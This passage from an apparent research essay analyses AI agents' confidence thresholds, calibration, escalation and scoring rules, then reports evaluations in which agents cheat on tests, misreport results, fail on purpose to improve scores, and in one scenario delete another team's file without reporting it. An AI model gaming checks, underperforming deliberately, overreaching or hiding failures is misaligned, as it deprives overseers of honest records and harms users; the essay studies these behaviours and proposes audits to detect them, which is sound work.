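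| Share of questions declined | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5, with added instruction | t = 0.9, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Without the added instruction, the 12 versions declined fewer questions when answering required more confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the stated threshold changes its belief about the answer. The versions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one was inconsistent on 40%.

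Poor forecasts don't fully explain these results. In another test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.04. The score rose to 0.18 when the same choice appeared without a question or an answer. Some models weighed their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the use of the threshold.

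Applying the threshold outside the model sometimes worked better than leaving the decision to the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, recalibrated its response using graded questions, and compared the result with the threshold t. This procedure answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5 and 4% at t = 0.9. It clearly outscored the models' own decisions at t = 0.5, but not at t = 0.75. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, it scored worse at t = 0.75 than abstaining on every question.

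Training the models to follow thresholds gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an untrained threshold of 0.3, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding a request for a brief reply raised that to more than 90%. Training on four thresholds made it follow the threshold more consistently, but asking for a brief reply still undid its caution.

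Stronger models respond more to the confidence threshold set for answering, but they don't follow it accurately. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which all four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse than a model that never answered when it was 75% or 90%. In another experiment Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

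### Criticism can cause too much doubt

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that the same model could be stubborn or too easily swayed, depending on what it was shown. Underreaction to failure therefore does not mean that language models are always stubborn.

The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It chose between two latitudes for a city, and they calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then showed it advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. Because they had made up the second model, they could have it agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer.

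Bayes' rule gives the right response to disagreement. If the model has confidence c in its answer and an independent adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the new confidence should be

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence typically changed 2.6 times as much as it should have after disagreement. In this example, a change that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37% and make it switch. After agreement, the change was only about 10% too large.

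When there are two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should not change a model's answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it and such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma should have switched only if its confidence was below 0.70, but it usually switched at confidence levels up to 0.96. A model that reacts this way will abandon many correct answers because of weak criticism.

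Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible to it. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, it changed its answer after disagreement 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. When the advice was blank, showing Gemma its first answer made its confidence 21 points too high. A control experiment with deliberately wrong first answers showed that the model wasn't just copying the answer it was shown.

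Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1-preview was also less likely to change an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't obtain the probabilities needed to measure its reaction to disagreement. All of these models are older, and receiving advice about latitudes is different from seeing a test fail. However, a software agent can usually see its earlier work, and seeing their earlier answers made the models less likely to change them.

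Language models can become more confident as they argue against an opponent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Their average estimate rose from 73% to 83%, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. When a model debated a copy of itself and the researchers told both sides that their chances were exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50% to 57%. The models received no verdict during the debates, so the increase was not a response to success.

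After a task, people seem to adjust their estimates of their own performance better than language models do. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four language models to predict their scores, then estimate them afterwards. A person who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically guess 16 afterwards. The models, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. In a game of identifying sketches, a version of Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14.

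Newer models are far more capable but still have trouble judging their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own research organization, Epoch AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the grading criteria. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch graded the quality of work rather than forecasts, but a model that prefers its own output would be poor at detecting a shortfall by reviewing its own work.

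An operator could limit both biases in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment by asking for the model's confidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier answer or any criticism, and then applying Bayes' rule outside the model. The operator would need to correct the confidence before applying the rule. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, disagreement from an adviser that is right 70% of the time should reduce the confidence to 39%, and the model should change its answer after all.

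## What does an agent lose when it stops acting?

Language models often react too weakly to failure, but an agent that reacts so strongly that it stops attempting tasks no longer finds out whether it would have succeeded.

A learner that underrates an option avoids it and so gets no new results to correct the mistake, whereas one that overrates an option keeps choosing it until bad results correct the mistake, which happens soon. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

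### A good agent that gives up

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and as before an error loses 4 points and an escalation loses 1. Acting loses 0.8 points per task on average, so the agent should attempt everything. But it doesn't know its success rate. It starts from a Beta(4,1) belief, which is what someone would hold after starting with no opinion and seeing three successes in three attempts. After s more successes and f failures, its forecast is

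(4 + s)/(5 + s + f).

The agent acts as long as its forecast is at least 0.75. If it fails its first task, its forecast drops from 0.80 to 4/6 = 0.67 and it stops. If it succeeds once and then fails, its forecast is 5/7 = 0.71 and it also stops. The chance of one or the other is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. An agent that succeeds on its first two tasks can fail once and keep acting, but later failures stop more agents. By the twentieth task 59% have stopped, and 69% stop eventually. Escalated tasks produce no results, so a stopped agent's forecast never changes.

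An agent that really should stop does so quickly:

| True success rate | Right choice | What the agent does | Loss compared with the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Escalate | Stops after about 5 tasks on average | About 3 points in total |
| 0.80 | Act | Has a 69% chance of stopping for good | 0.2 points on every task after it stops |

Stopping so early is a mistake even by the agent's own beliefs. After failing its first task, it still gives a 37% chance that its true success rate is above 0.75. With 1,000 tasks to come, knowing the rate exactly would improve its score by 141 points on average. Thirty more attempts would lose it about 10 points and provide much of that information. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies decisions whose outcomes appear only after an acceptance, and finds that the best standard for accepting starts lenient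 and becomes stricter as results accumulate.

An agent that acts less after poor results, without stopping completely, can still become too pessimistic. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The later samples therefore dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. Learners that use Bayes' rule have no bias on average, but most of them still underestimate the payoff, because a few high estimates balance many slightly low ones.

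### Results for only some of the tasks

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a related problem. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. A medical version is called verification bias. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they chose to test, so a method's accuracy among those patients can differ from its accuracy among all patients (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Similarly, an agent's success rate on the tasks it attempted may differ from the rate it would have achieved on the tasks it escalated.

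When outcomes are recorded only for the actions taken, it is easier to justify raising a threshold for action than lowering it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company that made small loans. If an AI system was stricter than the loan officers, the company could check whether the borrowers the system would have rejected had repaid. If the system was more lenient, the company had no repayment data for the additional borrowers it would have approved.

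Suppose lowering an agent's threshold would let it attempt another 10% of tasks, each of which would lose between 0 and 4 points instead of the 1 point it loses now. The change could save up to 0.1 points per task overall or lose up to 0.3 more, and past results can't narrow this range. An operator who changes the threshold only when past results support it can therefore raise it but never lower it. Starting with a strict threshold can also spoil what the agent learns later. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) found that policies learned from data collected under a harsh initial threshold were useless.

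Computer scientists call this kind of one-sided feedback apple tasting, because a taster finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner that bites into enough apples can still learn anything it could learn in the easiest standard setting.

Some systems get feedback only when they hand a decision to someone else. A coding agent usually sees test results when it acts, but a system that answers questions may learn the correct answer only when it escalates to an expert. If it is too optimistic, it stays that way because it never sees the errors in the answers it didn't escalate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small Qwen models. One method treated the observed accuracy at each confidence level as the true accuracy. After a few lucky results at one level, it stopped escalating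 there and never discovered its mistake. In 100 runs on one set of math questions, where an error costs 1, its excess cost compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was highest in the runs that escalated least.

The paper's method assumes that accuracy is near the low end of what the evidence allows, so it escalates more when it knows little. On medical questions, this reduced the average excess cost after 100,000 questions from 2,237 to 100. Caution helps here because the agent gets evidence by escalating. If it could get evidence only by attempting the questions itself, the same caution would stop it from learning.

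An adjustable caution setting can get stuck in the same way. Under the rule of conformal decision theory, an agent slowly becomes less cautious while it escalates. An operator who thinks an agent shouldn't earn trust by doing nothing might let λ fall only after a success. Suppose, as before, that λ rises by 0.095 after a failure and falls by 0.005 after a success. An agent that forecasts 0.80 on every task and starts with λ at 0.75 then needs nine successes in a row before it can fail once and keep acting. If its true success rate is 0.80, it has a 13% chance of getting them. Even if it does, a later failure will eventually stop it for good, because its 20% failure rate is above the 5% target.

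The operator's objection is reasonable because idle time is not evidence of skill. Lanzani's coin bettor kept returning to a losing bet because it treated idle rounds as confirmation. But an agent that has stopped acting still needs a way to resume that doesn't depend on results it can get only by acting.

### Ways to get results again

One way is to let a stopped agent attempt one task in 20, chosen at random. If the agent chose these trials itself, it could pick easy ones and its results would look too good. Another way is to let its caution expire, so that after it has escalated 50 tasks it forgets its record and starts again from the Beta(4,1) belief. Both help a good agent at the price of more errors by a bad one:

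| Rule after stopping | Loss if the true rate is 0.80 | Loss if the true rate is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Never try again | 200 points per 1,000 tasks | None |
| Attempt 1 task in 20 | About 100 points in total | About 30 points per 1,000 tasks |
| Start again after 50 escalations | About 22 points in total | About 50 points per 1,000 tasks |

Denrell and March noticed the same trade-off in organizations. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias against options that began badly, but also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad.

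Low-stakes tests can prevent most of what an agent loses when it stops acting, because in a test copy of its environment, even an agent that succeeds 60% of the time may lose less by acting than by escalating. The results are useful only if tasks in the copy are about as hard as real ones.

Trials are a poor choice if a single mistake can't be repaired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general, an algorithm facing such mistakes either asks a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, their algorithm asks less and less often and still avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts in situations close to ones the mentor has already advised on and asks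 in unfamiliar ones. It learns from the mentor's answers without having to find out what would have happened if it had acted alone.

Operators can use escalated tasks in a similar way. The agent drafts a solution before handing over each task, and the operator later compares the draft with what the person did. This costs little, but agreement with a person isn't the same as being right. Suppose each task has two possible answers, the agent is right 80% of the time, the person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on

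0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of tasks. An operator who treated the person's answers as correct would put the agent just below its threshold of 0.75 and keep it from acting. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in missing results where experts decide consistently. This helps less if the experts share a mistake.

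The person should also decide before seeing the draft. In two experiments on legal judgments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people were more accurate when they gave their own verdict before seeing an AI system's incorrect assessment.

### Guarantees with missing results

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method for a system that is told whether an answer was right only if it gives one. The system keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible confidence thresholds and picks a threshold at random for each question, favoring those with high weights. It reduces each threshold's weight according to the losses that threshold would have caused. A right answer counts as a loss of 0, a wrong one as nearly 1, and an abstention as slightly more than the target error rate.

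If the system answers, the result also applies to every other threshold that would have let it answer. If it abstains, it learns nothing about the answer, but every stricter threshold would also have made it abstain, so it reduces the weights of those thresholds. A long period of abstention therefore lowers the weights of the cautious thresholds until the system begins to answer again. This counteracts the hot stove effect without a separate schedule of trials.

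In a simulated conversation with a target of 10% wrong answers, GPT-5.4 got about 19% of questions wrong when it never abstained. With the method, the error rate among its answers fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions. The guarantee is much weaker, since it limits errors beyond the target, with 95% probability, to about 11 per 100 questions after 15,000 questions and 1.3 per 100 after a million. When 80% of the questions came from a harder dataset, the error rate was still 11% to 14% after 60,000 questions.

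Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, treat the opposite case, in which the system sees the correct label only when it declines to predict. Their method requests the label for a small, random share of cases and uses those labels to estimate how well every threshold would have done. They tested it on a monitor that sorted prompts into 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The monitor gave each prompt a set of categories meant to include the right one, and it requested labels for only about 5% of prompts.

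With the method's coverage parameter set to 75%, the sets contained the right category for 72% to 78% of prompts rewritten to evade the monitor, depending on the number of thresholds. For 8,584 prompts and 32 thresholds, the proof guarantees only that average coverage is at most 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Narrowing that gap to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts. Asking at random is therefore a good way to keep learning, but the formal guarantee is useful only for systems that handle very many cases.

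### When stepping back is unsafe

So far, escalating a task has always lost 1 point, and the person has usually got it right. In practice, the task may have to wait for a person to review it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month and spent 30 seconds on a post, they could check about one post in 200. A harmful post that stays up during the wait keeps doing harm.

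In one model of content moderation, leaving every post to the AI system or sending every post to people produces an average excess loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. The proposed method sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm of relying on the AI system's decision outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Its excess loss grows with the square root of the time in circulation, so if posts circulated for 100 times as long, the loss would grow about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

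Saketos and colleagues calculate how a queue changes the action threshold. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. With immediate reviews, the threshold is 0.75. If the experts have a probability μ of completing a review in each round, the highest threshold the best policy ever uses is

1 − [0.25 + 0.03 × (1 − μ)/μ].

The threshold is 0.69 when μ is 0.35 and 0.63 when μ is 0.2, and it falls further as the queue grows. Methods that ignored the queue kept escalating anyway. When μ was 0.2, they filled the queue in 41% to 56% of rounds, and their excess cost was more than 200 times that of the best method that accounted for the queue. Once the queue is full, the system has to answer every new question itself, including the ones it most needs help with.

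Stopping halfway through a task can also be worse than never starting. Suppose an agent has moved half the customer records to a new database. A person who takes over has to work out which records have moved, so escalating now loses 3 points instead of 1. The threshold for continuing drops to 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. An agent that started with a forecast of 0.80 and has since lowered it to 0.50 should finish the job, even though 0.50 would have been too low to start. The best time to be cautious is before the first step that is hard to undo. If the agent does stop, it should say what it has done, unlike the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests that stopped without explaining why. Standing still may also be dangerous for a robot, as it was for the one that froze among pedestrians in Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation.

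The person who takes over may also be wrong. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* found that, with only a few facts about each case, people ranked offenders' risk of reoffending about as well as algorithmic tools did, but the tools did better when more information was available.

Under Shaikh's formula for imperfect help, escalating is better than acting only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than 0.25. An error loses 4 points and escalating loses 1, plus another 4 if the reviewer is wrong. An agent that forecasts 0.80 but succeeds 60% of the time therefore loses an average of 1.6 points per attempt. If its reviewers are right 80% of the time, escalating loses an average of 1.8 points, so the agent should keep acting despite its shortfall. If they are right 95% of the time, escalating loses 1.2 points, so the agent should escalate.

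## Would an agent restricted for its misses learn to hide them?

An operator deciding how far to trust an agent needs accurate forecasts and results. But if shortfalls lead to restrictions, the agent benefits from a record that shows smaller shortfalls, which it can get without doing better work.

The twenty-task agent forecast a 0.80 chance of success on every task and succeeded on 12, a shortfall of 0.20. It could have reduced the shortfall in four ways. It could have forecast too low, such as 0.40, when an honest correction would have been 0.60. It could have chosen easier tasks. It could have steered its results toward its forecasts, for example by predicting failure on a hard task and then not trying. Or it could have reported two of its eight failures as successes, which would have halved the shortfall.

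An agent can learn to hide its misses without intending to deceive, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If developers keep the versions of an agent with the smallest recorded shortfalls, a version that happens to count doubtful results as successes has an advantage over one that counts them as failures.

### How a penalty lowers the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, its expected score is

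p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent's forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p, so its best forecast is the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose the operators add a penalty of k times any overshoot, the amount by which the forecast exceeds the result. A success brings no penalty because a forecast can't exceed 1. A failure brings a penalty of kq, so the expected penalty is k(1 − p)q. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

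2(q − p) + k(1 − p) = 0, so q = p − k(1 − p)/2.

With k = 1, the best forecasts are:

| True chance of success | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.925 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0 |

An agent with a true success chance of 0.80 would state 0.70. That is below its action threshold of 0.75, so it would escalate tasks it should attempt. On any such tasks it did attempt, it would succeed 10 percentage points more often than it forecast, and operators who looked only for shortfalls would see nothing wrong.

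If the operators knew k, they could correct for the distortion by lowering the threshold to 0.625, the forecast an agent would give when its true chance was 0.75. In practice the penalty is usually a restriction, and nobody knows exactly how much weight it carries in the agent's training.

The action threshold doesn't create this problem by itself. An agent scored only on the results of its decisions gains nothing by misstating the true probability, because a bias in either direction can only make those decisions worse. An extra penalty for missing the forecast penalizes the agent twice for the same failure, and the second penalty gives it a reason to forecast low.

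### Calibration without knowledge

Operators could instead penalize miscalibration in either direction, so that forecasts that are too low would also reduce the agent's score. But an agent that always forecasts its average success rate is calibrated, even if it can't tell an easy task from a hard one.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a much stronger result that Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of results, even if an opponent chooses each result after seeing all the earlier forecasts and results. The forecaster picks its forecasts partly at random, so the opponent can't know the next one, and Oakes's proof that no forecaster can always be calibrated doesn't apply. After T forecasts, the average calibration error shrinks in proportion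 to 1/T^(1/3), so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its tasks. An agent can even improve its calibration score by giving forecasts it knows to be wrong. In an example adapted from Haghtalab and colleagues, an agent's tasks arrive in groups of three. The first has a 50% chance of success, the second is impossible, and the third is certain to succeed. An honest agent forecasts 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 groups, its success rate on the tasks it forecast at 0.5 will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points through luck, and this difference counts as calibration error.

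A dishonest agent can remove that error. If it succeeds on the first task, it forecasts 0.5 on the impossible one, and if it fails, it forecasts 0.5 on the certain one. Its 0.5 forecasts then always include one success and one failure per group, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is worse, however, totaling 0.50 per group compared with 0.25 for the honest agent. The false forecasts also lead to bad decisions, because with a threshold of 0.75, the dishonest agent escalates half of the tasks it is certain to complete.

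Proper scoring rules have a different drawback, since their scores depend on task difficulty as well as honesty. An honest forecast of 0.80 has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while an honest forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of about 0.05, where lower is better. Operators who rank agents by Brier score will therefore favor those that get easier tasks.

Haghtalab and colleagues looked for a measure that gives honest forecasters a low penalty, however difficult the forecasting, without rewarding dishonest forecasts. They calculate the calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts. An agent that tries to balance an unlucky result with a false forecast can't know whether both will be in the subset, so it gains little. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve.

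*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, 2025) describes a measure that makes honesty exactly the best strategy if the agent has to make all its forecasts before it sees any results. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no reasonable calibration measure can do this when results arrive between forecasts. The argument is easiest to follow for measures that ignore the order of the tasks. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, and then ten that are certain to succeed. There is a one in 1,024 chance that it fails all of the first ten. If it has forecast honestly, it then has ten forecasts of 0.5 and no successes. If it also forecasts 0.5 on the ten certain tasks, it will finish with ten successes in twenty forecasts of 0.5, which looks perfectly calibrated. Any measure that favors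 calibrated records will therefore reward the dishonest forecasts.

The possible gain from lying can be tiny, though, because the situations in which lying helps the agent can be rare. Gokul and colleagues show how to get very close to full honesty by ignoring small calibration errors, which could be due to chance, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. For an agent with a long record, the remaining incentive to lie is negligible compared with the incentives that restrictions create.

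### Banks that forecast their own losses

Banks have faced such incentives for decades, because their required capital depends on their own forecasts of trading losses and on how often actual losses exceed them. Research has found these forecasts distorted both upward and downward.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined daily forecasts and results from six large American banks. The forecasts usually overstated risk, so losses exceeded them less often than they should have. But when losses did exceed the forecasts, the excess was sometimes large, and the days on which this happened came close together.

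*Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found a more extreme pattern at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Losses exceeded the forecast on only two of 7,354 trading days, whereas accurate forecasts would have produced about 74 such days. The pattern doesn't prove strategic behavior, because the paper attributes the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to a technical error, in which banks added up the risks of different businesses without fully accounting for how rarely those businesses all lose money at once.

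*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports the opposite distortion. After a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its forecasts more often in the following quarter. Underreporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need informative forecasts.

Both distortions make sense because a bank's forecast affects its capital requirement in two ways. A higher forecast of losses raises the requirement immediately. A lower forecast makes it more likely that actual losses will exceed the forecast, which can raise the requirement later and draw supervisors' attention. A bank with plenty of capital can afford to overstate its risk to avoid those later consequences, while a bank short of capital has more to gain from a low forecast now.

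The penalty may also be too small to deter a desperate bank. Under the Basel rule, the highest multiplier is a third higher than the lowest. Suppose a bank reports 70% of its true loss forecast. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the reported forecast on about 13 days a year instead of 2.5, which puts it in the red zone. But 0.70 × 4/3 is 0.93, so its capital requirement would still be 7% lower than if it had reported the true forecast. The rule therefore has to rely on supervisors' power to reject the model.

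An agent faces similar competing incentives if its operators give it more freedom for confident forecasts and take that freedom away when it misses them. Whether it overstates or understates its chances of success depends on which incentive is stronger in its training, so operators can't assume that penalizing shortfalls will make its forecasts cautious.

### Training models to state honest confidence

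Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding them with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. They trained a model to state its confidence q along with each answer, and changed the reward to

correct − (q − correct)²,

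where "correct" is 1 or 0. This is the usual reward minus the Brier score.

Subtracting a penalty for poor forecasts might seem to tempt the model to fail on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, it would. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0, whereas an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.24. The reward for correctness removes this temptation. If the model states its true chance p, its expected reward is

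p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which always rises with p. The honest attempt earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate failure earns 0.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and this penalty has no upper limit. Under this rule, the honest attempt at 60% would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so deliberate failure would score higher. Deliberate failure would also score higher on any other task with a chance of success below about 65%. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could lead larger models to give wrong answers on purpose with zero confidence.

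They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence:

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
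|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on those questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on those questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The rise in AUROC matters as much as the drop in calibration error because it means the model didn't just lower all its confidence levels. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its doubts before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. On math problems, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness and asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

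An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large enough that it could easily change the decision of an agent that should act at 0.75. The experiments also used short questions with known answers, so the reward could rely on an accurate check. If a model can pass the check without doing the task properly, the same reward trains it to predict whether it will pass.

### Do agents report their failures?

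Recent tests show that agents often cheat to pass checks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited each attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the challenges without cheating. An agent with these average results that forecast 41.5% on every challenge would have had no recorded shortfall. Its forecasts could have accurately predicted its score while being about 15 percentage points above its rate of honest success.

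Stricter instructions, including a warning that cheating would lead to automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some instructions than without them. Threatening an agent with consequences can therefore help, but operators have to check the effect on each model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. More capable models did not cheat consistently more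 or less than others, which suggests that the details of training matter.

In one case, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible, so the correct result was a failure. But the model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it triggered a security alert.

Some current models cheat much less often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are imprecise, with an interval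 from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

In one of these scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A record of completed tasks would count that run as a success. Similar behavior occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue can't show how common such cases are, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

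None of these tests restricted agents for missing their own forecasts, so they don't measure how much such restrictions would increase misreporting. They do show that many agents already produce false successes without that pressure, and that an agent's own account is not a safe basis for deciding how much freedom to give it.

### Keeping the record honest

Before work begins, the forecast should go into a log that the agent can't edit, so that it can't adjust the forecast to fit the result. The log should also include tasks that the agent later abandons, or it could improve its record by dropping those that are going badly. Collecting forecasts for a whole batch of tasks before revealing any results prevents the balancing trick in Haghtalab and colleagues' example. But an early forecast can still be deliberately low, and an agent that remembers its forecast can still steer its work to match.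 Operators can make this harder by asking for the forecast in a separate conversation and not showing it to the agent that does the work.

Someone other than the agent should then score the results, and using a different model as the judge is not enough. Kaddour and colleagues found that models' estimates were too high both for their own patches and for patches by another company's model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Some of this difference was justified, because GPT's patches did succeed more often. Tests that the agent can't see or change are better evidence, and so are checks by people.

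People can't check everything, but random audits can reveal a good deal. Suppose the twenty-task agent reports 16 successes, of which four are false. If the operators check two of the 16 at random, they have a 45% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If they check five, the chance is 82%. They should choose which tasks to check after the agent has reported its results, so that it can't take extra care over those tasks.

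Audits work only if the auditor recognizes a false success. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes test tasks that contain planted shortcuts. The system can detect the use of these shortcuts without relying on a person's or a model's judgment. Operators could mix such tasks into an agent's ordinary work, although an agent that avoids the planted shortcuts may still use others.

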